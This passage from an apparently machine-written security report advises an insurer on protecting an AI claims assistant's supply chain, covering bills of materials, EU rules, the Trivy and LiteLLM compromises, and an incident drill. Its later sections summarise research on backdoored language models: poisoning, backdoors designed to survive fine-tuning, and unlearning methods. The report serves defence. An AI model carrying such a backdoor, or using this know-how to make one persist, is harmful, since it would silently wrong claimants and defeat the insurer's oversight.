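The team should generate the software part of the bill from the finished container image, because a list made from the source code may miss libraries that the build adds. Each release needs a new bill. CISA's guidance allows a bill to leave out files that contain no code, but the insurer should still include the tokenizer, templates and configuration files, since changes to them can alter the model's answers.

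A software bill of materials becomes useful when somebody compares it with reports of new flaws. If a warning names a particular library, the team can search the bill instead of inspecting every server. A library's absence from the bill is reassuring only if the bill is complete, so CISA wants it to include every level of dependencies.

### What the law requires by December 2026

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is the main law here. It covers hardware and software products sold in the EU, and requires manufacturers to include a bill of materials in their technical documentation. Shan mentions this requirement together with reporting duties that began in September 2026, but the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the bill of materials only from December 2027.

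| Law or guidance | Whom it covers | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of products with digital elements on the EU market | Since 11 September 2026, they must report exploited flaws and severe incidents; most other duties, including bills of materials, apply from 11 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose AI models on the EU market | Since August 2025, new models need a public summary of their training content; most also need documentation for the companies that build on them |
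| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act | Banks, insurers and other financial firms in the EU | Since January 2025, they must keep a register of contracts for digital services |
| CISA and 17 partner organisations | Anyone who makes, buys or runs software | Voluntary guidance, published 29 July 2026 |
| G7 Cybersecurity Working Group | Developers and users of AI systems | Voluntary guidance, published 12 May 2026 |

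The Cyber Resilience Act probably does not apply to the claims assistant, because the insurer built it for its own use and doesn't sell it. If the insurer licensed the assistant to other insurers in the EU, it could become a manufacturer under the Act. The Act also requires less than CISA asks for, since a bill has to cover only top-level dependencies and the manufacturer does not have to publish it. Software offered purely as an online service is mostly outside the Act, as is free software that nobody supplies commercially. The insurer therefore can't rely on the Act to get a bill for the hosted model or for a volunteer's library.

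The AI Act may give the insurer a little more information about its base model. Developers of freely licensed open-weight models are exempt from much of the required documentation unless their models pose what the Act calls systemic risk, but they still have to publish a summary of the training data. The summary describes the main data sources in general terms, so it could fill part of the "made from" field but would not let the team check individual documents. For models on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

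If the insurer operates in the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act imposes the most immediate of the three duties. The insurer's contracts for the hosted model and rented GPUs would normally belong in the register, but a model downloaded for free involves no such contract. The register and the bill of materials will overlap, so the team can use the same name for each supplier in both. A lawyer can confirm which duties apply.

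## Containing and recovering from a compromised component

A bad component may still get past all of these checks, so the insurer should limit in advance what any one component can access and plan how to remove each type.

### Four ways to limit the damage

The second measure in the table concerns standing credentials, which stay valid and available whether or not anyone is using them.

| Measure | Effect on hidden code | Effect on hidden behaviour |
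|---|---|---|
| Separate environments for downloading, training and serving models | Keeps code in one environment from reaching the others | None, because a backdoor moves with the weights when the team copies them across |
| No standing credentials where untrusted files are opened | Leaves little to steal, though the code can still alter files on that machine | Very little, since a model needs no password to write a wrong decision |
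| Outgoing connections only to listed addresses | Blocks most theft and most new instructions, unless the attacker can use a listed address | Can stop a model's tools from sending data to strangers, but doesn't change its answers |
| Human approval for consequential actions | None, because the code doesn't ask | Stops the actions that a reviewer recognises as wrong |

The March 2026 attack on Trivy, the security scanner from Aqua Security, tested the first three. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) reports no sign that the attack reached the company's commercial product, which shares no build machines, credentials or signing systems with the free scanner. This is the company's own account, and separation may not be the only reason, because the commercial product also takes in new Trivy code only after a delay and a security review.

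The malicious Trivy first tried to send stolen credentials to the attackers' server, which a list of permitted addresses would have blocked. If that failed and it had found a suitable GitHub token, it created a public repository in the victim's GitHub account and uploaded the encrypted data there. Many build machines need access to GitHub, so their lists would have allowed the upload. The upload would have failed without the token, so the insurer needs to restrict both connections and credentials.

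Human approval is the main protection against hidden behaviour, but it is imperfect. Suppose a backdoor wrongly rejects 40 claims and staff notice one wrong draft in ten. About 36 customers would lose money they were owed. But the chance that staff notice at least one wrong draft is:

1 − 0.9⁴⁰ ≈ 0.985, or 98.5%

That helps only if they report it. A reviewer who quietly corrects the draft protects one customer and leaves the backdoor in place.

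### Aqua's incomplete recovery

In late February 2026, attackers stole a powerful access token from Trivy's automated build system. Aqua disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced credentials, but not all at once. GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026) explains that the replacement took a few days, during which the attackers could have used a still-valid token to copy the new credentials. On 19 March, the attackers published a malicious version of Trivy.

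Suppose the insurer's build system uses six credentials, one of which lets its holder read the other five. If the team replaces one a day in random order, a thief with that credential could read an average of 2.5 of the new ones before losing access. The team can avoid this by cancelling all six at once before issuing new ones, though its builds will stop in the meantime. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* also advises replacing credentials all at once.

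Nobody has shown that Aqua's attackers captured new credentials this way. Microsoft (2026) confirms only that they used access left over from the earlier incident. Proulx (2026), in *20 Days Later*, initially reported that Aqua had never replaced the main stolen token. He corrected this when another researcher noticed that scheduled jobs had failed from 28 February to 1 March and then recovered, as they would after a replacement. He still considered how the attackers got back in an open question. He also found that Aqua had not replaced a signing key in use since 2019, which a thief could have used to sign packages in the company's name.

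Aqua's second attempt at containment also failed. On 22 March, three days after removing the malicious release, Aqua found that attackers had used separately stolen credentials to publish two more malicious Trivy images on Docker Hub. They had also made some of Aqua's internal repositories public.

### Removing a malicious library

The team first disconnects every machine that ran the compromised library, leaving it switched on so that investigators can copy its memory and disk. It then cancels every credential those machines could read, using a device that never had the library. It rebuilds the machines from a known clean state, such as a container image whose hash it recorded before the first malicious release. It issues new credentials only to the rebuilt machines, because a machine that hasn't been rebuilt might send those to the attacker as well.

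Uninstalling the library isn't enough, because other malware can remain. On developers' computers, the malicious Trivy installed a second program that waited five minutes, then kept checking for something to download. After the LiteLLM attack, Sonatype's researchers, quoted by Help Net Security, recommended searching for such leftovers and said that rebuilding would often be safest. Malicious copies can also remain in caches after the supplier deletes the originals, so the team has to clear its private mirror before rebuilding. A clean vulnerability scan is weak evidence that a machine is safe. Docker points out that a scanner could not be expected to flag the malicious Trivy image, because the attackers did not exploit a known flaw.

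### Withdrawing bad weights

If a weights file contains hidden behaviour, the team removes it from every server and sets the start-up script to reject any file with the same hash. The team should keep one locked copy for investigators. If the file also contained hidden code, the team treats the machines that loaded it like machines that had loaded a malicious library.

The team then returns to an earlier version that does not descend from the bad file. An older fine-tuned model is no safer if it came from the same backdoored base. The team uses the ancestry records to find merged and quantized copies, because the start-up script won't recognise their different hashes. It also retrains any adapter trained on the bad base, using the replacement base. Training examples the bad model generated are suspect, and staff should recheck the decisions it drafted, starting with rejections and expensive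 approvals.

### Retraining after poisoned data

When the team finds poisoned training data, it lists every model trained on that data and every model derived from those. The build attestations for its own fine-tuning should provide most of the list. The team then has to decide whether to retrain each model or try to remove the backdoor.

Retraining reliably repairs a model only if all the poisoned data has been removed. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024), Goel, Prabhu and colleagues poisoned 1% of the images used to train image classifiers. Retraining without the ones they had identified did not repair the models, even when they had identified 80% of the poisoned images. Language models may differ, but if a labeller planted 250 bad examples and the team removed 200, the remaining 50 could still be enough for some of the attacks described earlier. The insurer should therefore discard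 everything that labeller supplied, including examples that look harmless.

Ordinary training on clean data slowly weakens some backdoors. Souly and colleagues continued clean pretraining for at least 1,700 steps on a model with a language-switching backdoor. The backdoor became less reliable, but how quickly depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data, and they could not explain the pattern. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) trained backdoored models on clean text for only 20 steps, or about 84 million tokens, and the backdoors worked as well as before. The insurer's 20,000 fine-tuning examples would contain 10 million tokens if they average 500 each. The comparison is rough because fine-tuning on these examples differs from training on general text, but it gives no reason to expect that fine-tuning would remove a backdoor.

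An attacker can also design a backdoor to survive further training. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that ordinary backdoors lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness after several rounds of clean fine-tuning, while backdoors designed to last kept more than 99%.

Unlearning, which trains a model to stop a particular behaviour, is more promising. If the team knows the trigger, it can train the model on examples that contain the trigger followed by a normal answer. If the trigger is unknown, the team can install a harmless backdoor and then unlearn it, in the hope that the attacker's backdoor disappears too.

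In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested this indirect method on an 8-billion-parameter agent with backdoors for actions such as transferring money or deleting files. Installing the second backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones. In some other cases, the attacker's trigger began to set off the second backdoor's action, which is why a defender should choose a harmless action. The researchers then trained the model to unlearn the second backdoor. Afterwards, the original attack worked less than 5% of the time in 21 of the 22 runs where they had trained the model to ignore that backdoor's trigger and carry on with the task, and in 14 of the 18 runs where they had trained it to point out the trigger and refuse.

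Bouger and colleagues had less consistent results when they put eight backdoors into each of several models and removed one at a time. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed the French one. Removing one that produced a fixed sentence left the French backdoor almost unchanged, and the fixed-sentence backdoors usually survived the removal of other kinds. Nobody knows whether a bias in claims decisions would behave more like the language-switching backdoors or the fixed-sentence ones.

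Removal can also make the model less useful. The agent's success on ordinary tasks fell by about four percentage points in the first group of Huang and colleagues' runs. *BackFlush* (2026) reports that one of its two removal methods damaged the model's general performance, but the other preserved it.

A defender's main difficulty is confirming that the removal worked. The researchers knew the original triggers and could test them, but a defender who resorts to the indirect method doesn't know them. Huang and colleagues also found traces of an original trigger inside a model that no longer acted on it. They did not use backdoors designed to survive removal, so their results may overstate how well removal works against a careful attacker.

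The insurer should retrain its fine-tuned model from a clean base model, which is relatively cheap. If the poison is in the base model's pretraining data, the insurer should switch to a different base model. It could use unlearning as a stopgap while it tests the replacement, provided staff check every decision.

### Documents, plugins and hosted services

If a document is bad, the team restores its last approved version in the store and the search index. If staff have a record of the passages used in each draft decision, they can recheck only the claims that relied on that document. They should also examine the same editor's other changes.

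A malicious plugin or tool server needs the same treatment as a compromised library, except that the team first turns the tool off and cancels its credential. The mail provider's log will show what an email tool sent and to whom, but the tool's own log may be false.

If a hosted service is compromised, the insurer can stop sending it claims, cancel its access keys and ask the provider which requests were exposed, but it cannot rebuild the service. It should not resume sending claims until the provider has explained how it blocked the attacker's access. The insurer cannot recover claims that have already leaked.

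### An exercise that starts at noon

The times in this exercise come from the first LiteLLM attack. To fix a bug, an engineer skipped the seven-day wait and installed the newest version of the gateway library at 11:00 UTC on the gateway server, a build machine and a laptop. At noon the insurer learns that the version is malicious.

**The first hour**

1. **12:00.** One person takes charge by phone and starts a written log outside the company's usual systems. Aqua's attackers deleted the online discussion of the February theft, so an intruder may be able to interfere with ordinary channels.
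2. **12:05.** The team stops all automated builds and blocks the bad versions in its mirror. The Apache Software Foundation's *Trivy Security Incident* describes a broader precaution: the foundation turned off every build tool it had allowed merely because GitHub had verified its publisher, and accepted that some builds would fail.
3. **12:10.** An engineer searches the bill of materials and the installation logs for the library, and finds the three machines. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) suggests checking with a pip command, but that starts Python and could run the malware again.
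4. **12:20.** The team disconnects the three machines. The malware was built to fetch further instructions from the attackers, and it can't receive any once the machines are offline. Claims wait in a queue.
5. **12:30.** From a clean device, the team cancels every credential those machines could read. The mailbox credential is safe because only the separate email program holds it.

**The first day**

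The team copies the disks, then searches connection logs for the attackers' addresses and its GitHub account for unfamiliar repositories. It also asks its cloud and model providers for records of any use of the stolen keys since 11:00. Sources differ on how long the bad versions were available. LiteLLM tells users to check installations made up to 16:00, and Dholakia and Jaff say PyPI had deleted the bad versions by then. But the search programs on LiteLLM's page stop at 12:44 by default. The insurer's searches should therefore cover the period from 10:39 until it is sure that none of its machines could still install the library.

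The team rebuilds the gateway from the last clean image, issues new credentials and discards anything the build machine produced after 11:00. If the malware could have written to a folder of weights, the team compares their hashes with the recorded ones, because altered weights can give a model hidden behaviour. Staff redo any draft decisions that passed through the gateway after 11:00, since it could have altered the answers. It could also have copied the claims. If personal data may have leaked, an insurer under EU or UK data-protection law normally has 72 hours from learning of the breach to notify the regulator, so a lawyer needs the facts that day.

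**The first week**

The team repeats its searches as new details appear. LiteLLM added a second attacker address to its list on 26 March, two days after the attack, so a team that had searched only once could have missed some connections. The team also replaces any credentials an attacker could have found using the stolen ones, and watches for attempts to use the cancelled ones. It then closes the gap that let one engineer skip the wait. Because Aqua's attackers returned after three days, the team keeps the incident open all week even if it finds nothing more.

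| When | Record needed | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| First hour | Bill of materials and installation logs | The team has to disconnect every machine that might have installed the library |
| First hour | List of the credentials each machine can read | It has to cancel all the company's credentials or risk missing one |
| First day | Connection logs stored on another machine | It cannot tell what left, so it must assume that everything readable did |
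| First day | Hash of the last clean image | It has to rebuild from reviewed source code, which could take days |
| First day | List of claims that passed through the gateway | Staff must recheck every claim since 11:00, and the insurer may have to notify more customers |
| First week | Name of whoever approved each update, and the reason | It may not find out how the library got in, and could admit the next one the same way |

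The insurer can rehearse the 12:10 search by picking a library at random and timing how long the team takes to name every machine that runs it. If that takes an afternoon, the rest of the first hour's timetable is unrealistic too.
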